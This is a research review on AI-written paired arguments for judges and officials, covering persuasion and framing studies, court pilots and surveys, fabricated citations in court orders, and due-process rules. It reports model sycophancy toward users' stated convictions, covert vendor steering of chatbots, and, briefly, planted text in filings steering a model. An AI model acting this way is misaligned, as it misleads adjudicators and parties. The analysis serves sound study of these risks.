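These experiments mostly measured opinions on questions with no correct answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. They also gave people arguments for only one side. With two advocates, each would presumably undo part of the other's effect, and the danger would be that one is more persuasive than the other.

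*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives an idea of how large that difference might be. In its first experiment, a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for a tuition policy by about 22 percentage points, one with Grok 4 by about 19, and a human campaign video by 13.5. If effects on opposite sides simply subtracted, readers would end up about 4 points closer to the better advocate's side when two models argued, and up to 9 points closer when a model faced the video. It is an open question whether effects subtract this way.

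Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment shows the effect of a second advocate more directly. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who started with the right answer, 60% abandoned it when a lone model argued against it, compared with about 13% when another model defended it in a debate. But the second advocate also made judges less likely to correct a wrong answer. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 78% changed their minds when a lone model argued for the right one, but only about 43% did after a debate. The lone-advocate groups were small, with 76 and 40 sessions, but the differences are large. A one-sided experiment can therefore show how persuasive an argument is on its own, but it will exaggerate the argument's effect on readers who see both sides.

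### How the question is put

Opposing arguments offer less protection against a slanted question, because both advocates have to answer it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in a contested term, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". Changing the term reversed which side a model supported in 17% of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4% for the three commercial ones. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 21% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

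Opposing loaded premises moved the models' answers 1.14 points apart on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for opposing terms. The premise in one version of a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, and the premise in another might mention economic growth.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects on questions with known answers in law, medicine and finance. In one question, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The model has to classify the problem, and the right category is "courts". Nine open models were right 55% to 62% of the time on neutral multiple-choice questions, 70% to 90% when the question suggested the right category, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one. Naming a wrong category in the question did much more harm than adding a misleading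 reason to a neutral question. The models were small or medium-sized, and stronger ones would probably do better.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) reports a smaller effect in medicine. Models' answers agreed with the direction of the evidence 76% of the time for neutral technical questions and 71.5% for slanted questions. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording had a much larger effect, raising the share of answers choosing one option from 4% to 69%.

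Giving a model more information does not reliably remove the effect of wording on its choices. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models read up to four cards of information, then chose between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either gains or losses. The effect of the wording fell within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit.

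All these studies measured a model's own answer. An advocate model cannot switch sides, so a slanted question would instead affect, for example, which facts it emphasises and which assumptions it leaves unchallenged. Nobody seems to have measured how much this weakens one of two paired arguments, but an invented example shows how it could happen.

Suppose a council is considering closing Mill Lane, outside a primary school, at the start and end of the school day. Cars have slightly injured six pupils there in ten years and seriously injured none. The closure would cost £40,000 a year and inconvenience 300 households, while a crossing guard would cost £15,000. An official gives a model all these facts and asks for the best argument on each side, using one of two questions:

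| Question | Case for closure | Case against closure |
|---|---|---|
| Should the council protect pupils by closing Mill Lane, or leave it as it is? | Cars have hurt six children, the council knows the danger, and a short detour is a small price to pay. | 300 households would lose access, traffic would move to other streets, and no injury was serious. |
| Should the council spend £40,000 a year closing Mill Lane, or £15,000 on a crossing guard? | A guard protects children at only one point, while a closure removes the cars and their fumes. | A guard deals with the main danger, keeps the road open and saves £25,000 a year. |

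With the first question, anyone arguing against closure has to defend doing nothing. The crossing guard may never come up, because it supports neither option. With the second question, arguing against closure is much easier, but nobody argues that six minor injuries in ten years may be too few to justify any spending. Both pairs of arguments are accurate and have one argument per side, yet an official could reasonably favour closure after reading the first pair and oppose it after reading the second.

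A better procedure starts with an open question, such as what the council could do about traffic outside the school. The official can then ask for the best argument for each serious option, even if there are three or four. In a legal case the options are often fixed, but the judge can still name both ("was the notice adequate or inadequate?") and leave contested terms out of the question.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* also advises testing the question in more than one wording. This takes little effort and can reveal points that appear under only one wording. Averaging the answers is less useful for finding a neutral one, because the shifts caused by opposite wordings can differ in size. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, wording that favoured one side moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording that favoured the other moved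 them only 0.23 points in the opposite direction. Consulting several models does not remove the problem either, because all ten models in the experiment moved in the direction of the wording.

### Which facts enter the prompt

The materials an adjudicator supplies can slant the arguments as much as the question does. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes prompts that gave models arguments for only one side of a divisive question. In many settings the models became much more likely to agree with that side, and they never became more likely to disagree. Something similar could happen if a judge uploads the appellant's brief before the respondent has filed. The model would write both arguments from the appellant's account of the facts, and the respondent's side would look weak because its best facts were missing.

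The obvious precaution is to give both advocate models the same complete materials. Suttle and Lillis's experiment supports this indirectly, since an advocate model that had read a summary of the parties' arguments usually beat a copy of itself that had not. If the record is too long to include, the adjudicator can have the model write one pair of arguments from each party's statement of facts. A point that changes between the pairs probably depends on a disputed fact, which the adjudicator can check in the record. No experiment has tested this second method.

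### When a weak side looks even

Giving each side one argument can make a lopsided question look close. This is called false balance, and it can happen even when readers know how lopsided the question is. In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side of various questions. Some of them also read a comment from one expert on each side, and they saw less difference than the others did between questions on which experts largely agreed and questions on which experts were divided.

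Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that false balance does harm, because an advocate for the wrong answer kept many mistaken judges from correcting themselves. The harm should be greatest in the easy cases that Re fears will start to look close, so judges may be better off without paired arguments in those cases.

One sensible remedy is to state how much support each side has, such as the number of courts that have adopted each reading of a statute, but Koehler's result suggests that this would only partly work. Another is to let an advocate model concede points or report that it could find no good argument, though concessions can reflect the model's own leanings.

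In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), models argued for or against a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The arguments against it often began by acknowledging its benefits, while the arguments for it often left out its drawbacks. An adjudicator who saw that difference could not tell whether it came from the policy or the model.

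### Unequal length, skill and tone

If one argument makes three times as many claims as the other, it has an advantage that may have nothing to do with the merits. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a restriction that cut the number of claims by about two-thirds also cut the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. This is another reason for equal word limits, with a full list of each side's supporting material attached. Limiting both sides to the same number of separate claims might work better, because the number of claims predicted persuasion more strongly than the number of words did.

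In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model tried to talk people out of believing conspiracy theories. Cutting its replies to about half their length did not make it detectably less persuasive, but forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments did.

Advocates can also differ in skill, particularly if they are different models. When Chen and colleagues instructed several models to rely on information, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17 percentage points to 13, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at about 19. The same prompt can therefore give one side an advantage. Using one model for both sides removes that difference, but its arguments may still be unequal. In a single open conversation, Velez and colleagues' models moved supporters of a basic income almost twice as far as they moved opponents. The arguments against a basic income may have been better, or its supporters may have changed their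 minds more easily.

The evidence on whether confident language makes arguments more persuasive is mixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did well against human persuaders because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models used fewer emphatic words than people did, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage. An adjudicator can easily ask for both arguments in plain language, without words like "clearly" or "undoubtedly". But a calm argument may still mislead more than an emphatic one if it makes many more unsupported claims.

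Labelling the arguments as advocacy may also do little to make readers discount them. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, although the margin of error includes a modest reduction. Experience may help more, since Claude became less persuasive over the course of Liu and colleagues' quiz. But adjudicators seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, so they have less chance to discover that a model is misleading them.

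### When the adjudicator shows a leaning

A judge might write, "I'm convinced the tenant is right, but give me the best case for each side." The first half of that request could make the model sycophantic and weaken its case for the landlord. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, as a statement, a belief and a conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. Their sycophancy scores were about 24 percentage points higher for the other versions, and rose with the user's certainty. "I am convinced" also produced more sycophancy than "the user is convinced".

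Dubois and colleagues found that turning a user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Judges can easily do this by leaving their own view out of the request. But the study used topics such as hobbies and health, had other models score the replies for flattery and excessive agreement, and did not ask for arguments on both sides. A court could test whether a leaning in the request affects paired arguments by running the same request twice, once leaning towards each party, and comparing the results.

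Macmillan-Scott and colleagues told models whether the user was liberal or conservative, and the answers moved towards the user's politics. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.7 for GPT-6 Luna. A system that remembers earlier conversations could pick up similar clues even if the adjudicator never mentions politics, so turning off its memory would be safer.

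### Deliberate distortion

All these distortions can happen by accident, but a party, a vendor or a user could also cause them on purpose. A party has the least control over the prompt but writes much of the material that goes into it. A lawyer who expects the court to use a model can propose a slanted question, or fill a brief with separate claims for the model to repeat. Text in submitted documents may also steer a model that reads them, so the arguments it writes may not be independent of the parties. A judge can reduce this risk by writing the question and choosing the materials without relying on either party's version.

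A vendor can affect every court that uses its product. Velez and colleagues cite an incident in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok brought up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which people quickly noticed. To test subtler steering, the researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it secretly argued against their view of a basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Opinions moved by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

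This is less reassuring for courts than for the public. The secret version had little effect partly because the subject never came up for 40% of its users, whereas an adjudicator who asks for paired arguments raises the disputed question every time. But a vendor could rarely anticipate a particular dispute, so a general tilt, for example towards employers or technology companies, is a more plausible danger.

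Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could influence contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, every model agreed to argue the assigned position in every conversation, but the experiment covered only one side of two political issues. Ho and Martin point out that a vendor may be involved in a case and could give courts a different product from the one other customers get. Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app with cars that never arrived. Ho and Martin recommend contracts that limit a vendor's ability to tell when a user is a judge. Comparing arguments from two vendors would also help expose a bias that only one of them has.

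Bias from the user may be the hardest to guard against, because an official who already favours a policy can keep asking until the opposing case comes out weak. If a model writes a noticeably poor argument for one side in 20% of attempts, five attempts will produce at least one about 67% of the time. The official could then truthfully report having considered both sides. Fixing the prompt's wording and the number of attempts in advance, and saving every result, would make this much harder to hide.

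### Policy decisions

On policy questions, a persuasive argument can mislead by presenting a value judgment as if it followed from the evidence. If both advocate models were asked to argue from the same agreed list of facts, the disagreement about values might be easier to see, although people may also dispute what belongs on the list.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used language models as devil's advocates in group decisions in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They asked groups of online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from a program that was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences, whom the researchers had removed from its training data.

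GPT-3.5 then challenged either the program's prediction or the group's majority view, by asking questions at the start or taking part throughout the discussion. Groups made significantly better use of the program when GPT-3.5 challenged its prediction throughout. Challenging the majority had no significant effect. Like the older research on human devil's advocates, these results support critiquing a recommendation more directly than presenting paired arguments. The gain came mainly in cases where the defendants were like those in the program's training data, not in cases where its predictions were no better than guessing.

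Chiang and colleagues also report that the groups with the best results rated their own performance and teamwork the lowest. This is another sign that participants' satisfaction with a procedure is a poor guide to whether it helps.

Later studies cover groups in which some members have more power than others. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member reported feeling less alone when a model argued against the majority. Another doubted that it was worth the mental effort if the decision stayed the same. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), counterarguments from a model broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere. When the model instead paraphrased the junior member's own view to keep it anonymous, participants often felt less safe and less satisfied. A committee might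 therefore do better to have the model write its own counterarguments than to have it paraphrase a dissenting member's view.

There is less evidence about giving citizens or officials AI-written cases for and against a policy. The closest test is an earlier part of Velez and colleagues' experiment, in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot promoted a positive view and the other explained the pros and cons. People who used the positive version ended up more favourable than those who used the balanced one by 0.17 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary, and the gap was still 0.10 three weeks later. This shows that a balanced account leaves people with different opinions from a one-sided one, but not that it improves their understanding or decisions.

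Officials also have to find the relevant arguments before they can weigh them, and finding them was the weak point in Ho and Martin's test on 88,800 public comments. Claude Fable 5 searched for objections that the agency lacked legal authority, or that people had relied on the old environmental rules, and checked whether the agency had answered them. It processed more than 500,000 words of comments, but it took only the top ten results from each search, so its search terms determined which objections it saw. In Ho and Martin's example, a model that searches for "law professors" but not "Sierra Club" could miss an issue that only the Sierra Club raised.

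At ten results each, 100 searches could reach at most 1,000 comments, or about 1% of the total. This may matter less if many of the comments repeat each other. But if the model then wrote the strongest case for and against the agency from this sample, an objection that its searches missed would appear in neither argument, and the reader would have no sign that it was missing. That objection could decide the case, because US agencies must respond to significant comments.

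Inspecting the model's search log is a good first check. A second check is to read a random sample of the comments that the model did not retrieve. If 1% of those comments raise a missed objection, a sample of 300 will include at least one of these about 95% of the time. If only one comment raises it, the same sample will include that comment about 0.3% of the time. To find objections that rare, the model has to read every comment instead of searching for the most relevant ones.

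## Pilots, field trials, surveys and errors in courts

Judges and arbitrators already use language models for research, summaries and drafting. Some may also ask for the strongest case on each side, but no trial or survey of working adjudicators appears to have measured that. Most evidence from real courts is about general assistants. It can show whether adjudicators use them, check their output, and make better or worse decisions as a result, but it is only indirect evidence about opposing arguments.

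### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report by far the largest trial. It involved 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judiciary. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. For each question, it retrieves the ten passages that best match its search terms and writes an answer with footnotes, which the judge can open to read the passages. The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups:

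- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a six-lecture course on using it in judicial work.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 judges received only the general course.

The targeted course led judges to use the tool much more than the general course did. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while those who had taken the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

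Districts where more judges had received both JudgeGPT and the targeted course resolved more cases. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had received both. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this led to 1,848 extra resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

The researchers made this estimate by comparing districts that had more judges in the first wave of training, in March 2024, with districts that had fewer. The court data stop at the end of 2024, before the two smaller groups started in February 2025, so the estimate does not compare the three groups. The district comparison cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of the chatbot. Judges also volunteered for the programme, so a district's share of trained judges depended partly on how many wanted to join, although the researchers found only small differences between the districts'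 trends before 2024.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. If the trained judges alone produced the increase, each resolved about 32% more cases than average while sending the chatbot about five prompts a week. The paper's summary statistics also give a maximum of 48 for the share of a district's judges who were trained, which cannot exceed 1. The estimate may still hold after a correction, but for now it is weak evidence that an assistant speeds up courts by this much.

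Mehmood and colleagues used the number of appeals as one of two main measures of decision quality. Appeals averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases and fell by less than 1% in the median district. This is mildly reassuring, but many people who lose a case unfairly cannot afford to appeal. The researchers do not yet know how often higher courts reversed the decisions.

The second measure was the quality of written opinions. A GPT model compared pairs of opinions, one written before the trial began and one written after it by the same judge, and was not told which was which. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, and 42% of the time for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs, and their choices matched the model's about 71% of the time, almost as often as they matched each other's (73%). The result covers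 only 259 judges, who had submitted the opinions through their course, and the difference could be due to chance. A model may also rate prose more highly when another model helped to write it, and neither measure shows whether the right party won.

In the chat logs, general legal questions made up on average 40% of a judge's use of the assistant, improving text 17%, writing new text 15% and finding sources 12%. The targeted course led judges to use the assistant more for improving and summarising text and less for general legal questions, where the researchers had warned that hallucinations were most likely.

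The researchers had no category for requests for opposing arguments. The closest category, requests to critique a draft judgment or a party's position, made up about 1.5% of use. Requests about how to decide a case were about five times as common. In one, a man had sued his brother for an account of the business he said their late father had left. The brother replied that their father had owned only the land and that he himself had founded the business. The judge asked the model how the case should be decided. The judge would probably have seen from the best argument for each brother that the answer depended on who founded the business, which a chatbot could not settle without the evidence.

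### Reviewing cases that nobody contests

In a default judgment, the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded. The court still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, but no opponent points out any flaws. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases, and court staff may have only a few minutes to check each case.

In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment to companies that buy old debts. Four had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another four should have resulted in a smaller award, and 37 contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before judgment.

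The team then built the Default Assistant, which uses GPT-4.1 to check each case against seven requirements. For each requirement, the reviewer sees a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations that link to the original page. The reviewer does not see an argument for each side. The software confirms that each quotation appears in the file before the model writes its explanation.

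In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. All had 80 minutes of training and a checklist of the requirements, but only some had the assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate in relative terms, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The table shows how often each group was right, along with the assistant's own accuracy.

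| Requirement | Student alone | Student with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 86% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 99% | 98% |
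| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 90% | 93% |

The simple average of the columns is about 88% for students alone, and about 93% both for students with the assistant and for the assistant alone. Students therefore did considerably better with the assistant than without it, but little better than the assistant did alone, as one would expect if they mostly followed its recommendations. They did catch some of its mistakes. The risk of following a recommendation showed in the 24 cases with a defective address, of which unaided students caught 18 and aided students caught 16. But aided students caught 18 of the 19 cases in which the amount requested did not match the complaint, compared with 11 for unaided students.

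The checklist may have helped too. In a separate sample of 100 requests for default judgment, six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, but the court had not rejected any on these grounds. The unaided students correctly rejected about 79% of cases with defects of that kind. They had more time than court staff, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the checklist.

The Default Assistant does part of what a lawyer for the absent debtor would do, such as pointing out when the plaintiff's own documents show that the last payment was too long ago. Neither the assistant nor an advocate model could detect that the debtor has already paid, or never received the court papers, unless the file contains some sign of it.

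For this kind of case, a list of requirements with quotations is probably better than paired arguments. California law specifies what a debt buyer must prove, so the list already contains most of the points an advocate for the debtor would look for. A second argument, for the plaintiff, would add little except reading time. Paired arguments are more useful when nobody can list the decisive points in advance, as in a dispute about whether a delay was reasonable. The study did not test paired arguments in either situation. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether staff keep checking the quotations once they are used to the tool.

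### Early help and late edits

An adjudicator who wants a model's arguments has to decide when to read them. The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial published in April 2026 by four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz. The trial compared students who used AI from the outset with students who used it only for a final edit. The participants were about 100 of the university's law students, all past their first year.

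According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students worked on an unfamiliar question about when restrictions on the use of personal property bind later owners. They had 75 minutes to write a memo that combined five legal sources into one account of the rule. They then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources, 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, and 20 minutes to revise it. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first memo. All the students did the two middle tasks without AI and used it for the revision.

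The professors had predicted that early use of AI would leave students with a weaker grasp of the law. The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the group did no worse on the multiple-choice questions. It also wrote better second memos, without AI. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that the advantage on the second memo disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first. He concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule and that they retained that understanding.

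A simpler possible explanation is that the AI group had a better document in front of them, since students could look at their first memo while writing the second. The multiple-choice questions, which students answered from memory, test understanding more directly, and the professors report only that early AI use did no harm there. The difference between understanding the material and having a good memo to hand may not matter much to a judge, who can consult the memo while deciding. It would matter at a hearing, where the judge has to follow and respond to arguments on the spot.

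After the final edit, weak memos were better but strong ones were worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted changes that made their wording less precise. That is plausible, but nobody revised a memo without AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the decline the AI caused. Some of the highest marks were probably partly due to lucky grading and would tend to fall at a second grading whatever the students did.

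The AI gave a neutral account of the law and never wrote opposing arguments. The students had to identify the weaknesses in the client's position and rebut counterarguments themselves. The trial therefore gives modest support to using a model early to understand unfamiliar law, but it does not show whether a judge should read two partisan arguments before or after forming a provisional view.

The result is also consistent with Schlegel's advice that judges and staff read the briefs and the record before they use AI. Students in the AI group were instructed to read the sources, check the model's account against them and ask follow-up questions. Students who had only read the model's summary might have done much worse. A sensible schedule would put paired arguments after that first reading but well before the judge is tired of the case and close to a deadline. Schwarcz advises limiting AI use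 under tight deadlines and using it only when one can assess and explain its reasoning, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

### Pilots in courts and arbitration

Courts in Los Angeles, Riverside and Michigan have piloted AI software from the company Learned Hand to summarise filings and draft memos for judges and their staff. A memo of this kind normally covers both parties' positions, but it presents the arguments they made, not the strongest ones available. The pilots show that judges are willing to try such software. However, none of these courts appears to have published a comparison of decisions made with and without it, so the pilots don't show whether it helps judges.

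In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence and lets the parties correct the summary. It then drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

The human arbitrator sees a summary of both sides but only one proposed result. If the draft awards a contractor $40,000, that figure may anchor the arbitrator's own decision. The association could reduce this effect by showing the arbitrator the best argument against the draft before the draft itself, which would resemble Re's automatic dissents.

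Letting the parties correct the summary is a good idea that could also be applied to paired arguments. A contractor will usually notice at once if the system has confused two invoices, while an arbitrator who has just opened the file may not. The parties are less useful for checking how the system weighs the evidence, because each will object to whatever hurts its case.

### What federal judges report

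Surveys can reach judges who have not joined a trial or a pilot. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in the four main categories. They received 112 responses (22.3%), only six of them from judges on the courts of appeals.

About 62% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so daily or weekly. They preferred tools built into legal databases. About 38% had used Westlaw's AI research, compared with 29% for ChatGPT and less than 1% for Claude.

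The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 4.5% used AI to inform decisions, 1.8% to make them, and 1.8% to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. The questionnaire did not list generating opposing arguments as a use. Judges who described other uses in their own words mentioned checking citations, preparing speeches and looking up facts, but none mentioned asking for the best case on each side. This suggests that the practice is rare among federal judges, although a judge who does it might have ticked "legal research" or "inform decisions".

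The sample was random, but the judges chose whether to respond, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. If none of the judges who didn't respond had used AI, the true share of users would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but it could still be well above or below 62%.

The answers also show that self-reports can be unreliable. Fifteen judges reported using one of the tools at work, then ticked "I don't use AI in my work" a few questions later. Some judges did not know whether their clerks used AI. One judge avoided AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who used them.

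Rules within chambers varied just as much. A third of judges let their staff use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. Several who allowed it did not want it to do the reasoning. One let clerks use AI for research but did not let it "reason or write for us". A judge with that rule might reasonably refuse paired arguments, because writing the best case for each side takes a good deal of reasoning. Another judge might see the arguments as material to reason about, like a lawyer's brief.

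Other reports describe uses a little closer to writing opposing arguments. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) mentions federal judges exploring AI to prepare questions for hearings. A model has to find the weak point in each side's case to write a hard question for that side, which is half of what an opposing advocate does. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a National Center for State Courts report on judges who adopted AI early. These judges found it most useful for administrative work such as planning training events and drafting speeches, and some also used it to summarise long filings.

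Lack of time may limit the use of paired arguments more than lack of interest does. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that speakers at a Stanford conference said some judges have more than 100 cases on some mornings and three-quarters of litigants have no lawyer. A well-made argument could add the most for those litigants. But two 500-word arguments for each of 100 cases come to 100,000 words, or nearly seven hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A judge in such a court could use paired arguments only for the few cases that look difficult, and would first have to identify them.

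### Errors in court orders

The most visible evidence about AI in courts is of mistakes. Two federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, as PYMNTS notes in its coverage of the federal survey. In the chambers of Julien Neals in New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and attributed quotations to them that they did not contain. In the chambers of Henry Wingate in Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted a state law. Both judges withdrew the orders and said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

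A party can also introduce a false authority into a court order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial court signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. The state's court of appeals suspected that AI had invented the cases and threw out the order in June 2025.

None of these errors is known to have come from a request for opposing arguments. They are still relevant because in each case nobody opened the cited authority before the judge issued the order. An adjudicator who requests two arguments has two sets of citations to check that neither party's lawyer has vouched for.

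An opposing party is an important safeguard against such errors. Lawyers for the parties pointed out the errors in both federal orders, and the wife challenged the Georgia order on appeal. The safeguard is weaker if the lawyers rely on the same kind of tool, and in at least one 2026 case the lawyers on both sides had used AI. It disappears when a judge reads arguments that the parties never see. If an invented precedent influences the judge but does not appear in the written reasons, nobody outside chambers can correct it.

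Reports of errors cannot show how often AI causes them, because nobody knows how many orders judges have prepared with AI or how many of those contain unnoticed mistakes. If parties notice and report one faulty order in ten, two known orders would suggest about 20 in total, and if they report one in a hundred, about 200. The public record is consistent with either figure.

The record also overrepresents errors that are easy to detect. Anyone with access to a legal database can discover that a cited case does not exist. It takes more work to discover that a real case does not support the proposition it is cited for, and it may be impossible to discover that a judge followed one of two arguments because it was better written. The harms that matter most for paired arguments are therefore the least likely to appear in case reports.

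Failures that staff catch in time also go unrecorded. One became public only because a judge described it to a researcher in the federal survey. A law clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

Helpful uses are just as hard to detect. A judge who asks a model for the best argument against a draft ruling, finds a real weakness and changes the result will probably publish an opinion that does not mention AI, so the losing party will have no reason to suspect that a model was used. Counting scandals will therefore make AI look worse than it is if helpful uses are common, or better than it is if most of the harm is subtle.

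Chat logs avoid some of these problems because they record what judges asked whether or not anything went wrong. Mehmood and colleagues already have the logs of hundreds of judges. They could search these logs for requests to argue both sides and check whether those judges' draft rulings changed afterwards.

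## Court rules and the parties' right to answer

A judge who reads a model's arguments may learn of a point that neither party made. Under the right to be heard, the judge must give each party a chance to answer the point if it may decide the case. Under the principle of party presentation, the parties choose the issues, so a court may have to ignore a new issue even if both sides could answer it.

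The US Supreme Court enforced party presentation in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, had charged clients for applications she knew would fail, and a jury convicted her of encouraging them to stay in the country unlawfully. On appeal, the judges asked three outside organisations to argue whether the statute was so broad that it violated freedom of speech, which was not the case her lawyers had been making. The parties were free to respond, and the judges then held the statute unconstitutional on that ground. The Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. It called party presentation "supple, not ironclad" and listed cases in which it had asked for extra briefing, but held that the appeal judges had gone much too far in taking over the case.

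An advocate model is a little like those organisations because it argues at the judge's request. The ruling does not stop an American judge from reading such arguments, but it limits how far the judge can rebuild a case around them. The judge has more freedom on issues the parties raised. In *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a court may go beyond the parties' legal theories on an issue properly before it. If a landlord and a tenant disagree about a repair clause, for example, the judge can rely on a precedent neither cited. Most of the useful points in paired arguments would probably bear on issues the parties had already raised.

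Judges in many other countries are freer to raise points of law themselves, as long as they consult the parties first. Article 16 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to invite the parties to comment before basing a decision on a point of law the judges have raised. Section 139 of the German code imposes a similar duty when a party has evidently overlooked a point, and article 17 of Quebec's code prevents a court from relying on grounds that the parties had no chance to debate. Judges in these systems could take a legal argument from a model much as they might take one from a textbook, and they would have to give the parties the same notice.

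### A moot case and an expired deadline

Suppose officials at an American public university remove a student from the campus newspaper, and she sues them in federal court, asking only for an order reinstating her. The judge asks a model for the strongest case for each side, and the argument for the university includes two points that its lawyers did not raise. The first is that the student has since graduated, so the case is moot. The second is that she sued 26 months after her removal, which was after the two-year limitation period for bringing her claim had ended.

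The judge must consider whether the case is moot, because the US Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes and the parties cannot waive that limit. The judge should check the graduation date in the record and then ask both sides for short briefs. The student might reply with information the model did not have, such as that she has enrolled for a master's degree at the same university and wants to rejoin the paper. Federal courts sometimes dismiss a case for lack of jurisdiction without further briefing when the record leaves no doubt, but here the answer may depend on facts outside the record.

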